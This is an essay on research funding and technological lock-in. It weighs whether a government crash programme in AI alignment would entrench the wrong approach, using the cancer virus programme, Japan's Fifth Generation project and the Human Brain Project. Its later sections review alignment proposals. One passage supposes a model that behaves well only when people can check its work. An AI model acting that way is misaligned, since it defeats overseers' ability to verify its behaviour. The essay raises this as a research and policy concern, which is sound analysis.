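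Scheffler, who wrote *A Contagious Cause*, a history of the programme, searched medical journals, annual reports and congressional testimony for the discovery that had persuaded people to spend so much, but found none. For every advocate of the theory that viruses cause cancer in humans, there were several prominent sceptics. The virologist Macfarlane Burnet thought there was no proof, and many doctors thought that the theory did not fit what they saw in patients, or that looking for causes distracted from finding treatments.

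The advocates won the money by arguing that cancer was too urgent to wait for agreement. Carl Baker, who later became the NCI's director, liked to count off at meetings how many people had died of cancer in the past few minutes. He and his colleagues discussed when someone would find a cancer virus, but not whether one existed. They wanted to prepare every stage at once, from discovering the virus to mass-producing the vaccine, as the Manhattan Project and NASA had done.

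They also borrowed their management methods from military and space programmes. Most American medical research depends on grants, which let scientists pursue their own questions once other scientists have judged the proposal. The virus programme used contracts, in which the government decides what work it wants and pays someone to do it. Its planners drew a chart of connected boxes that led to a cancer vaccine in five phases and three subphases. Wade found that the programme's working scientists thought the charts were absurd but harmless.

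### What the critics objected to

By 1971 three NCI scientists, Robert Huebner, George Todaro and Robert Manaker, each controlled between $6 million and $9 million a year. That was at least as much as the entire committee that reviewed virology grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the NCI's parent body. Panels of scientists were supposed to check the contracts. But Huebner's panel had seven members from outside the NCI, and six of them held contracts from the programme themselves. On one panel, members could vote yes without giving a reason, an abstention counted with the majority, and anyone who voted no had to justify it in writing.

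Huebner and Todaro also had their own theory to support. They had proposed in 1969 that animals inherit the genes of ancient viruses in their DNA, and that cancer starts when something switches on the cancer-causing genes, which they called oncogenes. Many virologists told Wade that this part of the programme seemed to exist almost entirely to support the theory. One complained of a "stampede" in which everybody ran the same way and ignored obvious contradictions. Nearly all the scientists Wade interviewed asked him not to name them, many because they feared losing their funding, and that kind of fear is bad for a field even if its leading theory is right.

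The pressure to find a virus also led to false alarms. In 1971 three teams with NCI contracts each announced a probable human cancer virus. Huebner and Todaro's laboratories soon concluded that the first was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cells, although later tests made this less certain. Rivals dismissed the second as a cat virus. In February 1975 the NCI was again convinced that it had isolated a human cancer virus, according to a headline in The Cancer Letter's *NCI To Slow New Center Development To Assure Funding For Existing Commitments* (1975).

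In 1973 the NCI's advisory board asked a committee led by the biologist Norton Zinder to review the programme. The committee reported in March 1974 that the programme was "full of conflicts of interest" and seemed "to have become an end in itself", according to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*. It said contractors had grown complacent because their contracts were renewed almost automatically, and some of their research was poor. Well-qualified scientists outside the programme could not always get the viruses and cells it produced. The committee wanted the NCI to end every existing contract within three years and open the work to competition.

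The committee's figures, with one number from the programme's reply, show how concentrated the money was.

| Virology funding in the early 1970s | Total | Number of awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NIH virology grants | $120 million | 2,000 | $60,000 |
| NIH grants related to cancer | $58 million | 1,090 | $53,000 |
| NCI virology grants outside the programme | $7 million | 100 | $70,000 |
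| Virus programme contracts | $42 million | 131 | $321,000 |

The programme's managers replied that June, in a document printed by the Cancer History Project (1974). They said the contracts supported 2,290 people, whose work had led to 1,183 publications in a year, and that 14 reviewers scored each proposal by secret ballot. They also said they had always meant the programme to add to ordinary grants, not replace them, and denied ever having thought the problem would be easy. But they agreed to create a new scientific review committee, with outsiders in the majority at each meeting.

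Zinder's committee thought the NCI was spending a suitable amount on virology and that viruses probably caused some human cancers. It wanted the same research under better management, so its report is stronger evidence that the contractors were a closed circle than that a rival theory was rejected.

Most of the people who wanted different research were outside virology. In 1974 the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria complained on national television that the cancer programme was being funded at the expense of basic research, and members of the advisory board partly agreed, according to The Cancer Letter. A 1976 report to the National Cancer Institute lists too little attention to environmental causes of cancer as a common complaint. Research in these fields continued, but nobody has shown how much more it would have achieved with the virus programme's money.

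### How the programme disproved its own theory

The virus programme abandoned a failed idea more readily than its critics might have expected. Its contractors spent years checking whether adenoviruses, which cause tumours in newborn hamsters, also caused cancer in humans. A scientist who surveyed cancer patients for the contractors recalls in *Steve Oroszlan* that the results were negative. Because his group had been paid to answer that question, it then moved quickly to retroviruses, another family of viruses. A scientist with a grant to study adenoviruses might have found it easier to keep studying them.

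Retroviruses store their genes as RNA. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered the enzyme that copies this RNA into DNA. The programme was not funding either man's work, though it had supplied Baltimore with virus. It then made $4.5 million worth of virus available to people who wanted to study the enzyme. Officials thought this had saved ten years, but several virologists told Wade that ordinary grants would have produced slower and sounder work.

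*How Tumor Virology Evolved into Cancer Biology and Transformed Oncology* (Varmus, 2017) describes how a San Francisco group that included Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus made the decisive discovery in 1976. Rous's chicken virus has a gene, src, that turns cells cancerous. By comparing the virus with a mutant that had lost src, the group made a radioactive probe that would stick to that gene and little else. They found that the probe also stuck to DNA from healthy chickens, then from other birds, and later from mammals. The gene was a normal part of animal cells, and the virus had picked it up from one of them. Later work confirmed that such genes do not belong to inherited viruses, which ruled out Huebner and Todaro's version of the theory. Damage to a cell's own genes could now explain most cancers without a virus.

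Defenders of the programme give it much of the credit for this. Scheffler and Aviles argue in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (2022) that the programme's own goals and laboratories led directly to the theory that replaced the viral one. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wrote in 1982 that the public was unfair to call the programme a failure. Baker quotes researchers in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* who say that it gave scientists the tools to recognise the cause of AIDS as a virus and work out how the virus acted.

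The case for the programme is strongest on materials. Viruses, cell lines and test animals of reliable quality were scarce in the 1960s, and few scientists can win a grant to mass-produce them. Wade and the Zinder committee both found plenty to criticise in the programme, but thought this part was valuable. The case for the research contracts is weaker. One person who knew the programme well told Wade that grants could have paid for the same results at between a sixth and a tenth of the cost. This was an opinion rather than a calculation, but many good virologists shared the view behind it.

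The programme ended in 1978 without a vaccine. That year a new NCI director asked a group of eminent scientists to take stock, and two Nobel laureates among them disagreed about hepatitis B. Researchers in Taiwan had linked the virus to liver cancer, and Baruch Blumberg wanted to develop a vaccine. Baltimore thought they should first understand how the virus caused cancer, and added that preventing liver cancer in Africa would not meet their duty to deal with cancer at home. Scientists later developed vaccines against both hepatitis B and human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. MIT News reports that about one in six cancers has a viral origin. The original bet was therefore partly right, but the people who made it were slow to value a cancer virus that mattered mainly in other countries.

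### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports a budget of ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and a staff of around 100 young engineers. They worked at a new central institute, ICOT, and had ten years to build computers that could reason with knowledge as well as process data.

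The planners chose logic programming and parallel hardware early on. In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given that Ann is Bob's parent, that Carol is Ann's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Carol is Bob's grandparent without step-by-step instructions. Parallel hardware uses many processors to work on a problem at once. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference as the core function of future computers, though nobody knew whether machines could acquire enough knowledge in this form to be useful.

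National pride played a part in the choice. Carl Hewitt, who had developed a rival approach to programming, argues in *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009) that Japan wanted to answer the charge that it only copied American technology. Researchers outside the United States had done most of the work on logic programming, so it seemed to be a way to get ahead of American companies. A government can give an approach a head start because it helps the country compete, whatever the approach's scientific merits.

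The project had critics from the beginning. Kazuhiro Fuchi, its head, recalled in 1992 that they had first called it reckless and later complained that it had missed its grand goals. In 1983 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out that American researchers had made nearly the same promises in 1958 (Garvey, 2018, *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*).

The two choices also conflicted. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, tries rules in order and goes back to try alternatives when it reaches a dead end. ICOT's engineers wanted a language for parallel machines and designed one that commits to the first rule whose conditions hold. It never goes back, so it lacks Prolog's ability to search for answers. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, argues that this change reduced some of the project's influence. Researchers in Sweden, the United States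 and elsewhere kept full Prolog and found ways to run it in parallel.

By 1992 ICOT had built working machines. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist and supporter of the project who evaluated it that June, thought it had reached its technical goals. But he had hoped it would prove logic programming superior beyond doubt, and it had only shown the approach was practical. He blamed this partly on a lack of time, but mainly on ICOT developing the applications itself instead of leaving that to people who needed them. Another evaluator, Bibel (1992), was more impressed, and in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* he praised the enormous gains from parallel processing.

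Companies did not want the result of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 New York Times story reporting that the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The computer industry had changed direction since 1982, but the project had stayed on its original path because of Japan's patience, which is normally an advantage. The same story says one clear benefit was that the project had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science.

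Japan did not stay committed to logic programming for long. According to KubeDojo's online history *The Japanese Threat*, a follow-on project moved ICOT's language to ordinary computers, and the institute closed in March 1995. The government had already begun another research programme, Real World Computing. Logic programming never became the foundation of computing, but it survives as a speciality, with maintained commercial software and an active offshoot that solves problems by narrowing down the values that fit a set of constraints. Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, thought it extremely well suited to processing human language, which engineers now do with neural networks.

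### The race that Japan's project started

Foreign programmes launched in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project cost far more than the project itself. Edward Feigenbaum, an American computer scientist, had built his career on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist, such as a doctor, by applying rules the specialist supplied. He advised the Japanese planners and praised their project at its launch conference in Tokyo in 1981. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense, warning that Japan was about to take over the industry. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book calling for a large American programme in response.

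| Programme | Planned budget, as Garvey reports it |
|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | $500 million over ten years |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States) | $1 billion over ten years |
| ESPRIT (Europe) | $1.5 billion over five years |
| Alvey (Britain) | $500 million |

The three replies add up to $3 billion, six times Garvey's figure for the Japanese project. Thirteen American companies also set up a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Garvey argues that the threat was largely imaginary, because Japan had no plans for commercial products, let alone for dominating the world economy. The threat gave Feigenbaum a way to revive funding for AI after a decade of cuts.

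The governments' AI programmes were reactions to one another, and excitement about expert systems spread across all of them, so their mistakes were less varied than might be expected from separate programmes. The boom collapsed at the end of the 1980s in both America and Japan. Garvey notes that American computer scientists called the Japanese project a failure but never judged their own programmes as harshly. One person at a conference on the Strategic Computing Initiative thought it was already a success because "We've got the money."

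Neural networks and statistical methods survived these years, as DARPA's speech recognition contests showed, so the boom did not lock AI into expert systems. The programmes' longest-lasting results were organisations and laws. New American and European rules let rival companies do early-stage research together, and ESPRIT grew into the European Union's general research programmes, which continue today.

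### The Human Brain Project

One of those general programmes later funded the Human Brain Project. In January 2013 the European Commission chose it as one of two "flagships", each due to receive about €1 billion over ten years. It ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and cost €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million.

Its founder was Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who had said in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed computer model of the human brain within ten years. Markram wanted to build it from the bottom up, by measuring cells and their connections and putting the measurements into a simulation on a supercomputer. He expected the simulation to combine the results of thousands of separate experiments and eventually help doctors understand brain diseases. Many neuroscientists thought it was far too early to try this. Nobody knew which details of a cell mattered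 for thought, and nobody had a theory they could use to check whether a simulated brain was working properly.

The dispute became public within a year. In the spring of 2014 the project's leaders proposed a plan for its next stage that removed cognitive neuroscience from the core of the project. Cognitive neuroscience studies how brains produce abilities such as memory and language. It was the main rival to Markram's approach because it starts from what the brain does and works down towards the cells. In July more than 150 scientists sent an open letter to the Commission, and about 800 eventually signed it. They criticised the project's narrow aims and its management, asked for an independent review, and threatened to boycott the project. If the review failed to fix the problems, they wanted the money to go to neuroscience more broadly.

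The project appointed a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of a large German research centre. In March 2015, his committee agreed with most of the criticism. The project replaced the three-man committee that had been running it, which included Markram, with a larger board, and brought cognitive neuroscience back. Under its new leaders, it focused on building shared tools.

By 2023 the Human Brain Project had not simulated a human brain, but it had produced a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the brain's regions, software for simulating parts of the brain, two computers inspired by nerve cells, and thousands of papers. Researchers can now use many of these tools through an online service called EBRAINS, which the EU granted a further €38 million to continue to 2026. Supporters consider this infrastructure the project's main achievement, and it is useful to people with quite different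 theories of the brain. Critics reply that the tools do not provide the understanding of the brain that the EU funded the project to achieve.

Markram's approach continued outside the project in Blue Brain, his separate Swiss programme, which ran until the end of 2024. In 2015, Blue Brain published a simulation of about 31,000 nerve cells from a rat, whereas the human brain has about 86 billion.

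### Why the choices did not last

America stayed with gaseous diffusion for so long because it worked. The three science programmes produced no vaccine, no computer that companies wanted and no simulated brain, so nobody had a working product to protect. An early bet on an unsettled science is more likely to fail than to become entrenched, and an obvious failure makes it easier for the field to move on. The risk of lock-in is greater when an approach works well enough to use but has faults that appear only later.

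It also helped that outsiders had their own funding. Even at the height of the virus programme, NIH grants for cancer-related virology totalled $58 million, against $42 million for the programme's contracts. Temin and Baltimore could therefore make their discovery without asking Huebner for support. ICOT's 100 engineers were too few to redirect a computer industry. The neuroscientists who signed the open letter could threaten a boycott because most of them had other funding.

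That independence affected how long the mistakes lasted. The Human Brain Project changed its leaders about 17 months after it began. Critics of the virus programme, many of whom would not give their names, were already complaining in 1971. The formal review came only in 1974, and it proposed taking another three years to end the contracts.

These three programmes are famous partly because they disappointed people, so they can't show how often rushed science programmes fail. The polio campaign was also rushed, but it produced a vaccine sooner than most people had predicted, even though scientists disagreed about whether anyone could grow the virus outside a living host or should be asked to try.

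Some of the losses may also be missing from the programme's records. Historians can add up what the NCI spent on viruses, but they can't count the students who chose virology because it had the jobs and might otherwise have studied chemical causes of cancer. If some of those students would have founded a better line of research, the damage outlasted the programme.

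## Could a government choose well before anyone knows what works?

The planners of the virus hunt and the Fifth Generation project committed to an idea before anyone could tell whether it would work. A more careful government might have chosen better, but only up to a point, because the evidence that separates good approaches from bad ones comes mostly from trying them, and someone has to decide when to stop trying.

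Arthur considered two ways a central authority could respond to lock-in. It could give the first users of a promising technology a right to compensation from those who adopt it later. If the right covers only a narrow design, later adopters will get round it, and if it covers a whole technology, such as steam power, it discourages others from exploring. The authority could instead pay for work on neglected technologies itself. But Arthur warned that nobody may be able to predict a technology's eventual returns, as the quarrels over solar energy subsidies showed, and that exploring many unknown paths is expensive.

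### The bandit problem

An authority that is unsure of the returns faces a bandit problem, as Arthur pointed out in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines can find out which pays best only by playing them. Trying an unfamiliar machine gives the gambler some information, but they may lose money by not playing the one that has paid well so far.

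An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible planner can go wrong. Everyone knows that approach A succeeds half the time. Approach B is new, and succeeds either 70% or 30% of the time. The planner thinks these rates are equally likely, so B's expected success rate is also 50%. B is worth trying because it might prove better.

Suppose B fails twice. The chance of two failures in a row is 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if B is the better approach and 49% (0.7 × 0.7) if it is the worse one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is better falls from 50% to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. Its expected success rate falls to about 36%, well below A's. A planner who now drops B has reasoned correctly. But if B is better, it will still fail its first two trials 9% of the time, and the planner, like the researchers in Zollman's model, will never learn that it was better.

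The full risk is higher, because bad luck can also come later. If the planner drops B whenever its failures outnumber its successes by two, the chance of eventually abandoning a better B is (0.3/0.7)², or 18%. For a margin of k failures, the chance is (0.3/0.7)ᵏ. Waiting for a larger margin makes this mistake rarer but wastes more trials if B is worse, so the best rule depends on how much the planner cares about later results.

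| Value of each result compared with the one before | Best time to drop B: failures ahead by | Chance of abandoning B although it is better | Average trials spent on B if it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (only the next result matters) | 1 | 43% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2 | 18% | 5 |
| 99% | 4 | 3% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 7 | 0.3% | 17.5 |

The first row describes someone like the adopters in Arthur's model, who take whatever looks best at the time. A planner who values the future does much better, which is an argument for having one. Yet the risk of settling on the worse approach never reaches zero, because a planner who values later results even slightly less than earlier ones will eventually stop paying for an approach that keeps failing. Robin Cowan, the economist who studied nuclear reactors, found in *Tortoises and Hares* (1991) that even a rational planner choosing between competing technologies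 can settle permanently on the worse one.

The planner in the example can at least return to B without penalty. Real programmes, however, build up skills, and *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) shows how skill alone can trap a single decision-maker. In its model, a person gets better at using a technology with practice, but every technology has a ceiling, so long-run progress requires switching to better ones. Each switch loses some expertise, and a bigger leap loses more. The person may never switch, because output would drop temporarily. This can happen even though the model has no rivals or other users to coordinate with. A crash programme under one director could get stuck in the same way, and the approaches least like its own would be the hardest to adopt.

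### Blind giants

Arthur advised a government with a clear favourite to back it at the outset, when a small push has the most effect. David saw the drawback for a government without good grounds for a favourite. His *Some new standards for the economics of standardization in the information age* (1987) describes public bodies as "blind giants". They have most influence over a technology when few people have committed to it, which is also when they know least about which version deserves support. By the time the evidence arrives, people have bought equipment and learned skills, and the agency can no longer change much at a reasonable price.

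An alignment programme would fit this description closely, because the field is small and its researchers still disagree. If a government waited for them to agree, it would know more, but by then it might have a much larger field to redirect.

David still saw a role for governments, suggesting that they could "try to delay the market from committing". Cabral and Kretschmer quote this phrase in *Standards battles and public policy* and test the idea by adding a policymaker to Arthur's model. In their model, one of two standards suits more than half of the people who will have to choose, but the policymaker doesn't know which. The policymaker watches the adoptions and can intervene once, by making the next few adopters take a particular standard. Cabral and Kretschmer prove that a patient policymaker, who cares about future users, should help the standard that is behind, by enough to cut the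 leader's advantage in half.

This works even though the leader is probably the better standard. An invented example shows why. Suppose 60% of people prefer the better standard, a lead of five locks the market in, and one standard is ahead by four.

| What the policymaker does | Chance that the better standard wins |
|---|---|
| Pushes the leader over the line | 84% |
| Nothing | 88% |
| Cuts the lead from four to two | 92% |
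| Cuts the lead from four to nothing | 88% |

Halving the leader's lead gives the other standard another chance if it is the better one, and if the leader is better, it will probably still win. Cutting the lead to nothing goes too far, because it discards the information from earlier adoptions. So a government can make the better standard more likely to win without knowing which one it is, although in this example only by four percentage points.

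The result depends on assumptions that may not hold for research. In the model, a standard's lead is evidence of its merit because people mostly choose the standard that suits them. If researchers choose an approach because it has the jobs, its popularity is much weaker evidence. Cabral and Kretschmer also found that a patient policymaker should wait until the market is on the verge of lock-in, when the evidence is fullest, but officials would have to recognise that moment before it passed. An impatient policymaker, who cares only about current users, should immediately back a standard that has a large lead. The people running a crash programme would be under pressure to do the same.

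Mobile telephones give some idea of the trade-offs between choosing early and letting technologies compete. The European Commission imposed a single standard early for second-generation networks, while American regulators left the choice to the market. Mobile phones at first spread faster in Europe, at roughly similar prices, and Europeans could more easily use them outside their own provider's area. According to Cabral and Kretschmer, these advantages later faded. The competing standards for the third generation both used CDMA, the technology that had survived the competition in America. Europe had chosen a less lasting technology, but it could change direction when the next generation arrived, so it wasn't locked in for long.

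Delay has another problem, which David himself raised in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*. Putting off an official standard can slow the spread of technologies whose parts have to work together, and an unofficial standard may still take hold and turn out to be a poor choice. Likewise, a government can't keep the choice of alignment methods open merely by delaying its programme, because companies will go on choosing methods for the models they release.

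### Could officials recognise a solution?

The planner in the bandit example knows whether each trial succeeded. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on alignment since before the current AI boom, argued in 2023 that officials would not be able to tell real solutions to alignment from false ones.

This difficulty has two versions, and more money can overcome only one of them. In the first, officials can judge results, but badly. Suppose they assess each trial of B correctly only 60% of the time. B will then appear to succeed 54% of the time if it is the better approach and 46% if it is the worse one. Two apparent failures lower B's expected success rate only to about 47%, and the planner needs about 26 times as many trials, on average, to become as confident as with clear results. A large programme might be able to afford that, though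 it would be expensive.

In the second version, a false solution passes every test that anyone can run today and fails only on a more capable system. For example, a training method might make a model behave well whenever people can check its work, but nobody would learn how it behaves when they can't. More testing would make officials more confident but no more likely to be right, because a true solution and a false one would produce the same results.

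Soares's objection is strongest against a programme that promises a finished solution by a certain date, since someone would have to certify it. It is weaker against a programme that supports a range of research, because officials can fund a sensible experiment without knowing whether the idea behind it is correct. If nobody can tell real solutions from false ones, the objection also applies to company executives and private donors. If some researchers can, officials need to identify them, which is easier than judging the science but still difficult when researchers disagree about who the experts are.

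The managers who passed over the centrifuge in 1942 had little evidence, but they understood the physics and could measure exactly how much uranium each machine separated. Officials running an alignment programme would have to make a similar decision without an agreed measure of success.

### Is there a single thing to solve?

Soares assumes that there is a real solution, which officials might miss. Friederich and Dung, of the universities of Groningen and Bochum, question this in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026). They argue that people who talk of "solving the alignment problem" often make five assumptions, any of which may be false.

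One assumption is that a system either is aligned or isn't. Another is that alignment is a natural kind, a category that exists whatever people call it, as gold does, rather than a convenient label for a mixture of different things. People also assume that alignment is mainly a technical and scientific problem, that they can realistically achieve it, and that they can clearly operationalise it, meaning turn it into something they can measure.

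The atomic bomb met all five conditions. It would either explode or not, the physics of fission did not depend on anyone's definition, and a test could show whether it worked. Alignment fits the conditions less well. Even the common definition leaves open whose intention should count when developers and users disagree, and no experiment can answer that. A system may also follow instructions reliably in one kind of work and badly in another.

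Friederich and Dung worry mainly that the Manhattan Project framing may push public debate and decisions towards developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. A government that believes a project will "solve" alignment may see less reason to slow down in the meantime, and may treat the project's announcement of success as permission to go ahead.

If alignment has no agreed definition, a programme's directors must pick one before they can set milestones. That choice might outlast any grant, as DARPA's decision to measure progress by accuracy did in speech recognition. Researchers who define the problem differently would appear to be failing when judged by those milestones.

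But if alignment is several problems, one approach is also less likely to drive out all the others. Researchers might keep different methods for different dangers, as cotton manufacturers kept two kinds of spinning machine. A problem can also deserve public money without having a single solution. Seat belts, better junctions and laws against drunk driving all reduce road deaths, though nobody expects them to solve road safety completely. Friederich and Dung's argument is a much stronger case against organising alignment research around one decisive result than against spending heavily on it.

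### Can experts and tests make up for ignorance?

Defenders of a programme can reply that officials need not judge approaches alone. They can appoint expert panels, pay for independent tests, and release money in stages as evidence comes in.

Panels help most when their members have nothing to gain from the decision, unlike the contractors who sat on the cancer virus programme's panels. Alignment is a small field, so most people qualified to serve would either want the funding or work with someone who did. Foreign researchers and specialists from nearby subjects could make panels somewhat more independent, though they would know less about the work.

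Results from independent tests can override a panel's prejudices, as results from DARPA's speech recognition contests overrode the prejudices of theorists. Some parts of alignment allow a similar contest. One team can try to make a model misbehave while another tries to stop it, and officials can see who won without understanding either team's theory. But such a contest would not expose a solution that works on the model tested and fails only on stronger systems.

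Staged funding addresses the bandit problem most directly, but only if the stages are long enough. A programme that ends a project after its first disappointing year follows the rule in the top row of the bandit table, which abandons a better approach 43% of the time. A programme that funds several attempts, preferably by different teams, makes that mistake much less often.

Leaving the choice to companies wouldn't remove the uncertainty either. Greenstein (1994), in *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors*, reviewed economists' work on how markets choose standards for computers and telecommunications, and found many ways they can choose badly. Where there are many small users, early adopters have a disproportionate influence on the standard, which may not suit later users. Where a few large suppliers dominate, coordination is easier, but each supplier promotes the standard it owns and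 may make its products incompatible with its rivals' so that customers find it hard to leave. Competition limits some of the damage, because suppliers have to offer new customers good terms and keep improving their products. Greenstein thought the choice between markets and government usually depended on which had the less serious faults in a particular case.

An AI company knows more than a government official about how its models work, and can test an idea for aligning them the same day. But because it also has a product to sell, it has reason to prefer a method that fits its existing models, makes them more useful to customers and doesn't delay the next release. Such a method could still fail on much stronger systems, and the company may not find out until it has built one.

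Companies do have one advantage over a single government programme, because if one company abandons a good approach after an unlucky start, another may carry on with it. A government could match this by funding separate teams that don't need one another's approval. It could also keep paying for an approach after early failures, when a company would have good commercial reasons to stop.

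## What would an alignment programme begun earlier have entrenched?

A rough test is to suppose that a government had started a crash alignment programme in 2016, 2019 or 2023 and backed whatever specialists then favoured. Plans and papers from the time show which approaches were available, and later work shows how they fared without the programme. Nobody can know what such a programme would have discovered, because its funding would have changed the field.

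### 2016: ideal agents and human values

In 2016 the White House held a workshop on the safety and control of AI and invited comments from the public. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints parts of the replies and of the report that followed. Officials concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", since AI as capable as a person at every kind of task was at least decades away. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, the government's research plan of that year, reported that most AI researchers also thought it was decades away. To start a crash programme, officials would have had to overrule most of their advisers. The plan did call designing human values into AI systems "an open research area", in a passage that GCRI (2022), an institute that studies catastrophic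 risks, later quoted to the White House.

The minority who worried about much more capable systems had two main approaches. One was to work out a mathematical theory of an ideal agent before anyone built a powerful one. For example, an AI that can rewrite its own program has to decide whether to trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and ordinary decision theory does not explain how it could. Andrew Critch of MIRI told the White House that machine learning researchers were used to building something and seeing what happened, and that this would be the wrong way to approach superintelligence. He wanted a theory people could use to reason about such a machine before switching it on.

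The other approach was value learning, in which an AI works out what people want by watching what they do. A common version assumes that people usually choose the option they value more, but sometimes make mistakes:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Here β measures how careful the person is. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. The formula gives 73% if tea is worth one unit more than coffee and β is 1, or two units more and β is ½. An AI that sees only these choices cannot distinguish a careful person with a mild preference from a careless person with a strong one. It has to assume something about how people make mistakes, and that assumption could be wrong.

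Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford gave the White House a list of four "shovel ready" topics that a programme could have funded. They were value learning, scalable oversight (keeping a system behaving as intended when people can give it little or no feedback), interruptibility (making sure an AI has no reason to resist being switched off) and reward hacking (stopping an AI from meeting its objective in a way nobody intended). Alex Kozak of X, Google's research laboratory for ambitious projects, recommended a similar list from the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and neither list mentioned interpretability.

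The Oxford list has aged well, and researchers still work on all four topics, because most of it describes problems instead of methods. The value learning entry was more specific. It was about how to infer people's preferences "automatically without direct feedback". Companies later adopted a method that depends on direct feedback from people, so a programme that followed the entry's wording closely would have missed that method unless someone had funded it under scalable oversight.

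### 2019: debate and human feedback

The evidence of which approaches led in 2019 is weaker, because it comes from the papers researchers were building on rather than from a consultation. Two ideas stood out, and both came partly from OpenAI.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, a method in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge who may know much less than they do. The hope is that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when a skilled opponent is looking for mistakes. Suppose one debater gives the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, which is too long for the judge to check. The opponent asks for the result halfway through and points to the half that contains an error. The debaters keep halving the disputed part in this way, and after ten rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check without help.

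Few real questions can be divided so neatly. A dishonest debater might also build an argument with an error that neither side can find, so the honest debater could not point it out. Researchers are still working on debate. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field by approach, lists six pieces of work on it from that year, including a new form of debate that Irving helped to design and a sketch of how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe.

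The second idea was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second network learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The developer then trains the model to produce answers with high scores. The formula that links scores to choices is the one from value learning, usually with β set to 1, so an answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons. In 2017 researchers used RLHF to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, and in 2019 OpenAI applied it to its language model GPT-2.

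RLHF became the standard way to turn a language model into a useful assistant, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. In *Safety without alignment* (March 2023), Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori called alignment with human values the "dominant paradigm" in AI safety and gave RLHF as the main example. They objected that people disagree about morality, so there is no single set of values for a developer to aim at. They wanted to base safety on logical reasoning, and proposed letting AI systems act only through theorem provers in a closed environment until those systems could reason about ethics.

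A programme begun in 2019 might have picked the approach that did best over the next few years. It might just as easily have picked debate, which looked more ambitious and had a stronger theoretical argument for why it could work on systems more intelligent than their judges.

### 2023: a four-year plan inside a company

OpenAI tried something close to a crash programme of its own. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) said the company would solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027, which is still some months away.

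OpenAI also said in the announcement that RLHF would not be enough, because it relies on people judging a model's work, which they could not do reliably once the model was much more intelligent than they were. It therefore planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, run it on a vast amount of computing power, and have it work on aligning stronger systems. The team would use AI to help people evaluate AI, search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside models, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

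The plan departed less from earlier work than the announcement suggests. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike's earlier team already aimed to train models with human feedback, to train them to help people evaluate other models, and to train them to do alignment research. Most of its members joined the new team. OpenAI promised the extra resources to the people and the agenda already in place, as someone worried about lock-in would expect.

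OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from about six unnamed sources that the team had never received anything close to its promised share, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not comment, but Leike had said publicly that the team was "struggling for compute". The promise was never clearly defined, and one source said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

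The team published one well-known experiment, in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. According to Kahn, a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated, which left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its resources. About 25 people remained when the team closed.

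We can therefore learn little from Superalignment about whether its approach was any good. OpenAI ended it because of a quarrel and competing uses for the chips, before the research could succeed or fail. Afterwards Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, emphasised testing current models more than theories about future ones.

### Explaining a model one neuron at a time

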